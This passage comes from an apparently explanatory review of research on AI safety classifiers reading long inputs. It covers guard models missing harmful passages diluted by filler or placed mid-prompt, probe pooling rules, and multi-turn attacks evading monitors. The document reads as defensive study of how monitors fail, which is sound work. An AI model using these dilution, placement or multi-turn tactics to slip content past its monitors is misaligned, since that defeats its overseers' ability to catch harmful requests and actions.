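The logit margin is the model's score for "unsafe" minus its score for "safe" at the decision token. Each point of margin makes "unsafe" about 2.7 times as likely relative to "safe", and the verdict flips when the margin crosses zero. With filler, the average margin on harmful inputs shrank in all six models, and in several, part of the distribution moved below zero. With copies, the margins mostly stayed level or rose slightly. The result with copies supports the idea that the 18-point loss in the control came largely from models outside this group of six.

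If filler lowers attention, which lowers the margin, which lowers recall, the three should rise and fall together. But they would also do so if length affected each of them separately. Chen and colleagues therefore also calculated partial correlations, which remove the part of each quantity that length predicts and compare what is left. They used 48 data points, from six models at eight lengths each.

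| Pair | Correlation | After removing the effect of length |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Margin and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

Most of the association remains, but it is weak evidence of cause. Margin and recall are linked almost by definition, because the sign of the margin is the verdict. The 48 data points also come from only six models. If one model generally attends more to harmful text and also happens to have higher recall, it contributes eight points to the correlation whether or not one causes the other. Chen and colleagues accept that other factors could be involved and claim only that the data are consistent with a causal chain from attention to verdict.

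### A few heads do most of the work

Attention to the harmful passage is concentrated in a small share of the model's attention heads. Depending on the model, the 5% of heads that attend to the passage most account for 28% to 52% of all attention to it. Llama Guard 3 has 1,024 heads, so 5% is about 50 heads.

To find heads that specialize in harmful text, Chen and colleagues divided each head's attention per token on the passage by its attention per token on the filler. In the worked example this ratio is 20. They ranked the heads by this ratio at every input length and selected the 5% with the best average rank. Most of these are between 40% and 70% of the way through the model's layers. The ratio stays high even in the longest inputs, but these contain so much filler that the harmful passage gets little attention in total.

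Fine-tuning on safety data seems to have strengthened these heads rather than created them. Chen and colleagues compared each guard model with the general model it came from and found that the heads ranked similarly in both, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.96 at 32,768 words. But each guard model's top heads gave the harmful passage 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention as the general model's top heads did.

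### Changing the attention directly

Intervening in the model and observing whether its verdict changes gives stronger evidence about cause. Chen and colleagues did this in two ways, using harmful inputs of at least 8,192 words.

First, they masked parts of the input. The six models flagged 47.8% of the unmasked inputs. This rose to 70.2% when only the harmful passage and the template were visible, and fell to 24.0% when only the template and an equally long piece of filler were visible. Both masked versions left the same amount of text visible, so the improvement came from keeping the harmful passage and not from shortening the visible text.

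The harmful passage was invisible to the classifier in the 24% result, so a flag doesn't always mean the classifier found the passage. Some of these flags may be ordinary false positives, and others may be reactions to the user's question, which is part of the template when a guard model judges a reply. The 70.2% is also hard to interpret exactly. The same models average 79% on ordinary 256-word inputs, and Liu's results suggest that masking itself could cause some of the difference.

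Second, they multiplied the decision token's attention to the harmful passage in the specialized heads, then rescaled the weights to sum to one again. Recall rose by 1.5 points when they doubled the attention, 3.8 when they quadrupled it and 6.4 when they multiplied it by eight. The same change in an equal number of random heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points. This method can't be used as a fix because it requires knowing where the harmful passage is, but it led to a fix that doesn't require this.

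The masking test shows that visible filler causes much of the loss. But masking also removes any influence the filler had as evidence of safety, so the test doesn't show that the filler works by drawing attention away. The amplification test isolates attention and shows that these heads affect the verdict, but the effect is small. Even an eightfold increase produced less than a third of the gain from hiding the filler.

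One possible explanation is that the intervention came too late in the process. It changed only what the decision token reads directly, but in a normal input other tokens also collect information about the passage and pass it on. Filler could weaken those indirect routes too. The filler's content could also push the verdict toward "safe." Attention to the passage is an established part of the cause, but the experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, so the size of its contribution is unknown.

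### Finding harmful sentences in a list

Ghorbanpour and Fraser studied dilution in general language models, using the numbered-sentence task described earlier. They tested versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with seven or eight billion parameters. They used three sets of social media posts and online comments, labelled for hate speech, offensive language and toxicity. For every setting, they generated 128 lists, each a random mix of harmful and harmless sentences of about 30 tokens.

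The dilution test kept the number of harmful sentences fixed, at values between 10 and 100, and added harmless ones until the list had up to 200 sentences. Recall, the share of harmful sentences that the models found, fell on all three sets as the list grew. Precision fell too. Making harmful sentences rarer would lower precision even if the models' judgment stayed the same, but it would not lower recall.

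Like the main test by Chen and colleagues, this one makes the input longer while the harmful share falls. In a second experiment, Ghorbanpour and Fraser varied only the share. They raised it from 5% to 50% in lists at several fixed lengths from 600 to 6,000 tokens. Recall rose with the harmful share at every length, and for Qwen2.5 and Mistral the pattern continued up to 30,000 tokens. This experiment complements the control with copies, which varied only the length, and is more direct evidence that share matters because the input still contains ordinary harmless text.

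A larger share of harmful sentences didn't improve every measure. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless sentences, was best when about a quarter of the sentences were harmful. Beyond that it leveled off or declined, because the models mislabeled more harmless sentences.

Longer lists also lowered recall, but length alone may not explain the drop because the task also gets harder. When a quarter of the sentences are harmful, a model has to list about five sentence numbers for a 600-token input and about 50 for a 6,000-token one. A guard model gives a single verdict in both cases.

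In a list, the models marked about as many sentences harmful as there really were, even when they marked the wrong ones, which was not the case when they judged sentences one at a time. Llama 3 called 71% of the posts in the hate speech set hateful when it judged them individually, although only 38% were, and it flagged far fewer in a list. Some of the lost recall therefore comes from the models labeling fewer sentences as harmful overall, much like the guard models' shift toward "safe".

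A revised version of the paper, *On the Sensitivity of Instruction-tuned LLMs to Harmful Sentences in Long Inputs* (2025), uses Llama 3.1 and reports the same main patterns. These results may understate how well safety classifiers would perform, because a model that marks the wrong sentences may still detect that the input contains something harmful, which is all a classifier needs to do. They may also overstate it, because every list in the dilution test had at least ten harmful sentences, making up at least 5% of the text, while a single harmful request in a long document may make up well under 1%.

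## Whether harm is caught at the beginning, middle or end

The recall figures given so far for guard models are averages over several positions of the harmful passage. Experiments that move only the passage, keeping the input's length and the passage's share of it fixed, have found different worst positions. Guard models miss harmful passages most often in the middle of long prompts, while general language models that list harmful sentences usually do worst when those sentences are at the end. Some detectors of planted instructions do about equally well at every position.

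### Guard models at five positions

In their main test, Chen and colleagues place the harmful passage at the start of the filler, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through it, or at the end. For a 100-word passage, neighbouring positions are about 39 words apart in a 256-word input and about 4,070 words apart in a 16,384-word one.

The edge-middle gap measures the effect of position. It is the average recall at the start and end minus the average recall at the three positions in between. If a model catches 70% of harmful passages at the start, 60% at the end, and 40%, 35% and 30% in between, its gap is 65 − 35 = 30 percentage points. The table shows the average gap across models.

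| Text under review | Gap at 256 words | Gap at 16,384 words |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 6.7 points | 30.9 points |
| Replies | 0.1 points | 17.9 points |

Both gaps grew with every doubling of length in this range.

Each passage appears at only one position, so the test compares different passages across positions. If the benchmark spreads them evenly, each position has about 150 harmful prompts and 70 harmful replies at each length. One position could get easier passages by chance, so the 6.7-point gap at 256 words may be partly noise, but a 31-point gap is far too large to explain this way. Models may also be more likely to flag harmless passages at the ends, but Chen and colleagues report only recall by position, not false positives.

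### Prompts and replies

In long prompts, recall was much higher at the beginning and end than in the middle. In replies, recall was highest at the beginning at every length, and about the same at the end as in the middle. The edge-middle gap does not show this difference because it averages recall at the beginning and end. If recall at the end and in the middle were equal, a gap of 17.9 points would mean that recall was about 36 points higher at the beginning.

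Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the chat template. They suggest that guard models check both ends of the user's turn for instructions, but mainly the beginning of the assistant's reply for signs of safety or harm. This is plausible, since the first sentence of a reply often shows whether the assistant is refusing. But they offer it as an interpretation, not as the result of a separate test.

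Distance from the decision token can't explain the difference between a passage at the end of a prompt and one at the end of a reply. In both cases, only the template's closing text comes between the passage and the decision token.

Classifiers might miss more harm at the end of a long reply because it is far from the user's question, and many replies are hard to judge without the question. A harmful passage at the beginning directly follows the question, but at the end of a 16,384-word reply, about 16,000 words of filler separate the two. Repeating the question after the reply would test this explanation. If recall at the end then rose, distance was probably part of the problem.

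### The end of the longest prompts

The end of a prompt loses much of its advantage in the longest inputs. Recall for harmful content at the end fell from 55.5% at 16,384 words to 31.3% at 32,768. The edge-middle gap, averaged over prompts and replies, shrank from 24.4 to 17.1 points because recall at the end fell closer to the low recall in the middle, so the smaller gap was not an improvement.

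Chen and colleagues note that some models also give unreadable answers at this length, which makes the results harder to interpret. Context windows are another possible cause. An input of 32,768 words is roughly 44,000 tokens. When inputs grew from 16,384 to 32,768 words, overall recall fell most, by 18 to 29 points, in four guard models built on Qwen models with a standard window of 32,768 tokens. Guard models built on Llama 3.1, which has a window of 128,000 tokens, lost at most 6 points.

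Truncating the inputs to fit the context window would have removed the passages at the end and kept those in the first half. If the models instead processed the whole text, the last part was beyond the range of positions they normally handle. Recall for each model at each position would help show whether either happened.

### Differences between guard models

Chen and colleagues describe three groups of models, based on inputs of 8,192 and 16,384 words. They name seven models as examples.

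| Group | Guard models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lost in the middle | NemotronReasoning, GuardReasoner, YuFeng-XGuard | Gaps of 44.1, 38.0 and 37.6 points |
| Robust | gpt-oss-safeguard, PolyGuard | Overall recall stays high |
| Total collapse | WildGuard, ShieldGemma | Recall near zero at every position |

A small gap can therefore mean that a model detects harm everywhere or nowhere. Models with similar gaps can also differ a lot in recall. At 16,384 words, NemotronReasoning had an overall recall of only 20% and a gap of 44 points, which implies that it caught nearly half of the passages at the ends and almost none in the middle. GuardReasoner's overall recall was 50%, which implies roughly 73% at the ends and 35% in the middle.

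NemotronReasoning and GuardReasoner have the two largest gaps even though they reason before giving a verdict. Frontier models are far more capable, but researchers found in 2026 that they also miss more dangerous actions as transcripts of AI agents' work grow very long.

### Harmful sentences in a list

Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested the effect of position using lists of 1,500 tokens, or about 50 sentences, a quarter of which were harmful. They put all the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third of the list, or spread them throughout. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 found the most harmful sentences when they were in the first third and the fewest when they were in the last. Spreading them out gave results close to the average of the three.

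This differs from hiding one passage in a document. When a quarter of the list is harmful and all of it is in one third, three quarters of the sentences in that third are harmful. The pattern might be different for a single harmful sentence.

The answer format could also make the models miss more sentences at the end. They listed the sentence numbers in ascending order, so a model that stopped too early would leave out the last ones, a mistake that a guard model can't make.

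Mistral was an exception, doing slightly better on two of the three datasets when harmful sentences were in the middle than at the beginning. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that this comes from sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a fixed number of the tokens before it. That seems unlikely, because the original Mistral 7B had a 4,096-token window, which would not have excluded anything in a 1,500-token list.

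### Harmful text inside harmless tasks

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied what models do when a user asks them to perform an ordinary task, such as translation, on harmful text. Their main test covered nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, the models produced harmful output for 51% of the texts they were asked to translate.

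The position test used only six older models: Gemma, Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers shortened 94 hateful texts to about 100 tokens each. They combined each one with four harmless texts of the same length, so every input was about 500 tokens long and 20% harmful. They then compared the results with the hateful text in different positions, from first to last. Two people judged whether each output was harmful.

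The riskiest position depended on the model. Llama 3 produced harmful translations most often when the hateful text was in the third slot (80%), and Llama 2 when it was in the fourth (51%). Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo also produced them most often when the text was in the middle and least often when it was last.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Vicuna showed the opposite pattern, producing fewer harmful translations when the harmful text was in the middle than when it came first. This was because they left the middle of the text out of their translations, not because they refused more often.

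Both patterns can occur because the model tends to overlook text in the middle. It produces a harmful translation only if it includes the harmful text and does not refuse, so the rate of harmful translations is the product of two probabilities. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Model | Position | Includes the text | Does not refuse | Harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely refuses | Beginning | 98% | 98% | 96% |
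| Rarely refuses | Middle | 80% | 98% | 78% |
| Often refuses | Beginning | 98% | 40% | 39% |
| Often refuses | Middle | 80% | 70% | 56% |

In this example, both models overlook some of the text in the middle. One rarely refuses anyway, so skipping text makes its output less harmful. The other refuses less often because it fails to notice the harm, and this increases harm more than skipping text reduces it.

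When Chu and colleagues asked the models to write about the topic of the text instead of translating it, moving the hateful text to the middle did not significantly increase harmful output.

The study measures compliance rather than classification, so a model that translates harmful text may still have recognized it as harmful. In a separate translation test, the researchers told the models to check the text for safety first. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful output fell by 72 percentage points to 28%, and the other five models' rates fell below 5%. The models could therefore recognize much of the harmful text that they had been translating. That test did not vary the position of the harmful text, so it is unclear whether a safety check would reduce the differences between positions.

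Raising the share of harmful text from 10% to 100% lowered the rate of harmful translations by 29 to 49 percentage points in Gemma, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. These inputs were about 1,000 tokens long, with the harmful text at the beginning.

### Detectors with little or no position effect

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector for prompt injections that take effect only when a trigger occurs. The researchers inserted such injections at five positions in 100-word email excerpts, with 500 documents per position. At a threshold where it flagged no harmless documents, the detector caught 98.6% of the injections at the beginning and 99.2% at the end, a difference of three documents.

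The detector in *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) did best when the planted instruction was at the beginning and worst when it was in the middle. Even in the middle, its accuracy was between 96.9% and 99.6% on four test sets, so position made a difference of at most 3.1 points.

These results are compatible with the large gaps in guard models. A detector that is almost always right can show only a small position effect, and a 100-word excerpt is less than half as long as the shortest inputs in the guard model test. The detectors also look for instructions in text that normally contains none, which may be easier than recognizing many kinds of harm.

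### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Length | Task | Weakest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, prompts | 256 to 16,384 words | Give one verdict | Middle |
| Chen and colleagues, replies | 256 to 16,384 words | Give one verdict | Middle and end |
| Ghorbanpour and Fraser | 1,500 tokens | List the harmful sentences | End, in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
| Chu and colleagues | About 500 tokens | Translate or refuse | Third slot in Llama 3, fourth in Llama 2 |
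| *Defusing Explosive Prompts* | 100 words | Detect a planted instruction | No clear difference |

Length probably matters, both in absolute terms and relative to the model's context window. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, asked six general-purpose models about facts at the beginning, middle or end of a text that filled between 6% and 100% of the window. When the text took up no more than half the window, the models were more accurate on facts at either end than on facts in the middle. In longer texts, the advantage at the beginning disappeared while most of the advantage at the end remained, so accuracy increased as the fact got closer to the end.

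The safety results only partly match what Veseli and colleagues found. Guard models have the expected weakness in the middle, but in the longest prompts recall dropped sharply at the end and was lowest there, even though that study found stable accuracy at the end. The lists of sentences filled about 18% of Llama 3's context window and 5% of Qwen2.5's, and at those lengths recall at the end should have been high.

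The chat template may explain some of this. In a guard model's input, the end of a prompt is usually right next to the template's closing instruction, which reminds the model of the task. Ghorbanpour and Fraser put their instructions before the list, closest to its first sentences. Testing the same models on the same lists with the instructions at the beginning, the end or both would show how much their placement matters.

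### The theory of position bias

Some position bias comes from the design of transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute part of this bias to causal masking, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

Suppose an input has three tokens, and each attends equally to itself and every token before it. After one layer, the third token holds equal amounts of information from all three. The second layer averages the three again, but by then the second token also holds information from the first. The first token's share of the third token's information is therefore (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 61%. The table shows how this continues.

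| Layers | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 78.7% | 17.6% | 3.7% |

Early tokens gain influence because later tokens keep passing on information from them. Wu and colleagues proved that in a simplified model with only attention layers, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100% as the number of layers grows.

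Positional encodings work against this. They give the model information about the distance between tokens, and common types weaken attention to distant ones. For the decision token, the nearby text is the end of the input. One simple encoding subtracts a fixed amount m from the match score for every token of distance. With t layers, the most influential token is then about this many tokens back:

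distance = t / (eᵐ − 1)

With 32 layers, the peak is about 3,200 tokens from the end of the input when m = 0.01 and about 300 when m = 0.1. A stronger encoding moves the peak toward the end of the input, and more layers move it toward the beginning. RoPE, the encoding in Llama and Qwen models, has the same trade-off but usually weakens distant attention more gradually.

This formula gives a single peak, but guard models reading long prompts catch harm well at both ends. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds residual connections, through which each layer adds its output to a token's existing representation instead of replacing it. These connections preserve information from recent tokens and, together with causal masking and positional encodings, often produce a U-shape, with the most influence at the two ends. Across 30 combinations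 of model and dataset, the average discrepancy between predicted and measured influence was 0.09 with residual connections and 0.62 without them.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found the U-shape in a 24-layer Qwen2 model before any training, with or without RoPE. The trained model's curve had a similar overall shape. Chowdhury describes the untrained model's U-shape as a starting point that training might overcome, and does not claim that a token's influence directly measures how well a model can retrieve it.

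### Comparing the theory with the results

The U-shape fits the results for prompts of up to 16,384 words, and the template may help explain why the gap grows with length. If the template puts 300 tokens before the user's text, that text starts almost halfway through what the classifier reads in a 256-word input (about 340 tokens), but within the first 2% in a 16,384-word input. A passage at the start of a long text is therefore much closer, in relative terms, to the position that causal masking favors.

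The difference between prompts and replies is harder to explain. The theory accounts for position but not role, so it predicts the same pattern for both. Chowdhury argues that smaller U-shapes form between boundaries within a text, and the template's markers could be such boundaries. This might explain why models do well at the ends of a user's turn, but it would also predict that they do well at the end of a reply.

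The theory does not predict the collapse at the end of the longest prompts either, since it does not model a limited context window. For the sentence lists, causal masking alone would explain why the beginning was best and the end worst in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. But GuardReasoner, which is built on the closely related Llama 3.1, does well at both ends of long inputs. For the theory to explain both results, the balance between the opposing forces would have to differ considerably between the two tests.

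Mistral catches slightly more harmful content in the middle, which could match the single peak in the formula of Wu and colleagues. With the right balance, the theory can fit nearly every pattern in these experiments, so a match found after the results are known is weak evidence. A stronger test would first estimate the balance for a particular guard model, then predict its recall at each position.

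The theory fits the translation test, where harmful output was more common when the text was in the middle, if models refuse less often because the text has less influence there. It does not explain why the peak was in the third slot for Llama 3 and the fourth for Llama 2, or predict how large any of these effects should be. A planted instruction that stands out clearly from the rest of an email may still be easy to detect where its influence is low.

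Training also shapes position bias. YuFeng-XGuard and Qwen3Guard are both built on Qwen3-8B, but Chen and colleagues describe only the first as "lost in the middle", so the design of the underlying model can't explain the difference.

Wu and colleagues found that training affected the U-shape in small networks that had to find the right item among eight. The U-shape appeared when the right item was always first or last in the training examples and the network had a positional encoding, but not when the right item was equally likely to be anywhere.

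*Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) reports a similar result for classifiers. The researchers trained detectors on text with injections only at the beginning, only in the middle or only at the end. Each detector worked well on injections at the position used in its training but much worse on injections elsewhere, although the one trained on the middle generalized better than the other two. The training data differed only in the position of the injections, so it must have caused these differences.

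Developers train guard models on short prompts, which may have a similar effect. In a short harmful prompt, the harmful text is always near the start or end of the user's turn, so a guard model can learn to rely on text near those boundaries. Its training data includes few harmful passages that are thousands of words from both.

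## Probes that pool scores across tokens

A probe can score the tokens of a harmful passage directly, whereas a guard model's classification depends on the information that reaches its decision token. The passage's distance from the end of the input therefore matters less for a probe, but the probe has to combine thousands of scores, most of them from harmless tokens, into one. The pooling rule largely determines whether the probe misses short harmful passages or falsely flags long harmless inputs.

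### Five pooling rules

In the table, s_j is the score of token j and n is the number of tokens. The formulas follow Kramár and colleagues but leave out the learned constant b and the function σ.

| Rule | Pooled score | Depends on share? | Depends on order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) · Σ s_j | Yes | No |
| Attention-weighted mean | Σ exp(m_j)·s_j / Σ exp(m_j) | Yes, but less | No |
| Exponential moving average | Highest E_j, where E_j = α·s_j + (1 − α)·E_(j−1) | No | Yes, each score mixes with those just before it |
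| Maximum | Highest s_j | No | No |
| Maximum of rolling means | Highest mean of k tokens in a row | No | Yes, high scores must be close together |

The attention-weighted mean uses a second learned score, m_j, to set how much each token counts. The moving average starts at zero and moves a fraction α of the way toward each new token's score.

Kramár and colleagues built more elaborate versions of some of these probes. In these versions, a small neural network first transforms each token's activations. Several "heads", each with its own learned weights, then pool the tokens separately, and the probe adds up their results. Their rolling probe has ten heads and takes an attention-weighted mean over each window of ten tokens.

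The table describes only the pooling step. Filler before a harmful passage can also change the activations that the probe scores for that passage, but filler after it can't.

A probe can also skip pooling and read only the last token, so it relies on the model to carry information there from earlier tokens. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) found that such probes consistently performed poorly.

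### How averaging loses a short passage

Suppose a harmful passage has 50 tokens that each score +4, every filler token scores −1, and the probe flags inputs with a mean score above 0. The scores in an input of n tokens add up to 250 − n, so the mean is 250/n − 1. The probe flags the passage in inputs shorter than 250 tokens and misses it in longer ones. At 1,000 tokens the mean is −0.75. At 900,000 it is −0.9997, almost the same as the −1 of an input with no harmful text.

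The mean equals 5 times the harmful share of the input, minus 1. The passage therefore has to make up more than 20% of the input to bring the mean above 0, and its position makes no difference. Lowering the threshold to −0.9 would extend the limit on input length to 2,500 tokens. But real filler does not score exactly −1 everywhere, so the means of harmless inputs vary too. Once the passage raises the mean by less than this variation, no threshold reliably separates harmful inputs from harmless ones.

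Position matters again if the probe checks the running mean as text arrives. It immediately flags a harmful passage at the very start, before filler can dilute the mean. If 200 or more filler tokens come first, the running mean never rises above zero.

Attention weighting raises the length limit but does not remove it. If each harmful token gets 20 times the weight of a filler token, the probe in this example catches the passage in inputs shorter than 4,050 tokens. At 900,000 tokens, each harmful token would need about 4,500 times the weight of a filler token.

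A probe trained on short inputs may not learn such extreme weights. Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention was sharply focused on the right item at those sizes but spread out as they repeatedly doubled the set size.

### How taking the maximum multiplies false alarms

With maximum pooling, the passage in this example scores +4 regardless of input length, but each filler token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token crosses the threshold independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n tokens does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses p = 1 in 100,000.

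| Harmless tokens | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 900,000 | 99.99% |

Keeping the false-positive rate at 1% for 900,000 tokens would require an error rate of about one in 90 million per token. But real tokens are not independent, and a document about computer viruses may trigger many false alarms while a cookbook triggers none. The fraction of harmless inputs with at least one error therefore probably grows more slowly with length than in the table.

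Rolling means reduce this problem because a single stray token has less effect on the score. In a window of ten tokens, one +4 among nine scores of −1 gives a mean of −0.5, which is below the threshold. Three such tokens are enough to cross it, and a 50-token passage of +4 scores fills whole windows, giving them a mean of +4. False alarms still become more likely with length because a longer input has more windows, but each false alarm requires several errors close together or one very large error.

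How much a moving average smooths depends on α. If the running score is −1 and α is 0.5, one token scoring +4 raises it to 1.5, above the threshold. If α is 0.1, it takes three such tokens in a row to cross the threshold.

### Google DeepMind's test on million-token inputs

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested these rules on requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained all but one probe only on short inputs. The training set had 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless ones and 41 multi-turn attacks.

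To make long test inputs, the researchers asked Gemini to recall code repositories related to a request and filled the rest of the prompt with that code. The harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. At that length, a 50-token request makes up about 0.006% of the input. They put the harmful request before all the code, after all of it, or just before the last repository. The third position is not necessarily near the middle of the input.

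They chose each probe's threshold on short inputs, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The results below therefore show how well both the probe and its threshold carry over to much longer text.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |
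| Exponential moving average | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Maximum | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Maximum of rolling means (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The mean and maximum probes fail in the same ways as in the worked examples. The rolling probe largely avoids both problems, and Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments.

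In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe raised no false alarms and missed nearly nine in ten attacks. This contradicts their statement that attention probes "overtrigger" on long inputs, which would mean too many false alarms. Dilution does fit the results, and they write in the same passage that taking the maximum prevents it.

The 82.1% for the 20-head maximum probe may exaggerate the effect of adding heads. More heads give the probe more maximums that can go wrong, but the result also depends on luck in training. The researchers trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on short inputs, and the results of maximum probes varied widely between starting points. When they repeated the selection with less weight on missed attacks, the 20-head probe's false-positive rate on long inputs was 23.4%. The rolling probe selected this way missed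 10.0% of long attacks and had a 0.4% false-positive rate, so its 3.0% also depends on how heavily the selection weighs missed attacks against false positives.

The number of long attacks in the test is unclear. One appendix of the paper lists 1,718, and another lists 436 after removing those that overlapped with the training data. The reported percentages fit neither total, but nearly all of them fit a total of 231. If the test had 231 long attacks, the rolling probe missed seven and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14, but this difference could be due to chance.

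The prompted classifiers show that length does not have to reduce recall. Flash missed 8.6% of short attacks and 6.1% of long ones, while Pro missed 16.0% of short attacks and 13.4% of long ones. The two sets contain different attacks, so these results are not evidence that length helps. Only the smallest model, Flash-Lite, did much worse on long inputs, missing 55.4% of long attacks and 11.4% of short ones. The guard models that Chen and colleagues tested lost most of their recall at a small fraction of this length.

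Across all nine test sets, which also include jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations, the selected probe had a weighted error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Flash and 2.2% for Pro. In the results table, a variant of the rolling probe has an error of 2.5%, which is also worse than both Flash and Pro, although Kramár and colleagues write that this variant outperforms all the language models.

### The missing breakdown by placement

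Kramár and colleagues report only a combined miss rate for the three placements of the harmful request, with no breakdown in the appendices. The totals still allow some conclusions if we assume that the 231 attacks were divided equally, with 77 per placement.

The mean probe caught only two attacks, so it failed at every placement. The attention probe caught 28. If the harmful request was in the same place in all 28, the probe caught 36% of attacks with that placement and none of the others. The rolling probe missed seven attacks. If those seven all shared one placement, it missed 9% of attacks there and none elsewhere. Position could therefore have a large effect on the attention probe, but at most a moderate effect on the rolling probe.

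The study also does not separate the effect of input length from the effect of the harmful request's share of the tokens. The requests are short and the long inputs are all close to the maximum length, so the share falls as length rises. This falling share is the obvious explanation for the mean-pooling probe's failure, because the mean weights every token equally, but the monitored model might also produce weaker activations for a harmful request in a long input.

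### Training on long inputs

Adding long inputs to the attention probe's training cut the share of long attacks it missed from 87.9% to 1.3%. Its pooling formula did not change, so attention weighting can work at this length if the probe learns large enough differences in weight. The percentages for the version trained on long inputs do not fit the same test counts as the others, so it was probably tested on a somewhat different set.

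This training cost 22 times as much as training on short inputs. The main obstacle is memory, because a model with 4,096 activations per token, stored in two bytes each, produces about 8 gigabytes of data for a single million-token input. The full set did not fit in the memory of the researchers' AI chips, so they built software that kept moving data in and out.

Training a probe takes little compute, so using 22 times as much once may be acceptable, but it becomes a problem when developers train thousands of probes to compare designs. Kramár and colleagues compared about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The search rediscovered maximum pooling early on. The final design, which takes both the highest and the lowest values across the tokens, missed 4.8% of long attacks and had a false alarm rate of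 1.7%.

This probe was trained only on short inputs, as the paper says, but the error score that guided AlphaEvolve's search for the design was computed partly on long inputs. The rolling probe is therefore better evidence that a design can handle long inputs when none were used to develop it.

### Attacks spread over several turns

The rolling probe did worse on conversations that begin innocently and become malicious over several turns. The harmless conversations in this test also discuss cybersecurity and imitate such attacks, so they are harder to classify than ordinary traffic.

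| Classifier | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on similar harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Maximum | 30.5% | 3.3% |
| Maximum of rolling means (selected) | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Exponential moving average | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 20.8% | 13.1% |

The false-positive rates appear to come from only 61 conversations, so each conversation changes them by 1.6 points. Even so, the rolling probe's miss rate was about nine times as high on these attacks as on the million-token ones. A ten-token window works well for a request that is harmful on its own, but when the harm comes from how several turns fit together, there may be no ten-token window that captures it. The training set also contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, so more examples might help without any change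 to the pooling.

### Anthropic's smoothed scores

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) that changing only the pooling rule can greatly improve a probe. They used mean pooling to train probes to detect prompts seeking information about biological weapons, then compared mean pooling with a moving average (α = 0.5) when running the probes.

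The probe with mean pooling did worse than a separate classifier that needed 0.6% of the main model's computing power, while the probe with the moving average did better than one that needed 2%. The researchers attribute mean pooling's weakness to long inputs, where dangerous content may be a tiny fraction of the text, but they do not report results by input length.

In the Gemini study, the moving average had a 13.5% false alarm rate on long inputs. One reason may be that α = 0.5 smooths over only a few tokens. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses heavier smoothing. During training, it averages the scores in each window of 16 tokens so that one falsely high score can't cause a whole conversation to be flagged. When the probe is in use, it replaces the window with a moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

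Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also changed how the probe learns from conversations that turn harmful late. Each training conversation has a single label, but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two conversations share a harmless opening and only one later becomes harmful. Standard training pushes the probe toward a 50% score for the opening, because one of the two conversations is labeled "harmful". Their method instead gives most weight to the tokens the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, which lets the probe score the opening as harmless.

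The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Smoothing and the new weighting each lowered the share of successful attacks, and the two together lowered it most. The best probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. They cut the test data to at most 20,000 tokens, so these results don't show whether the smoothing is enough for inputs near a million tokens.

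### Isolated keywords and scattered evidence

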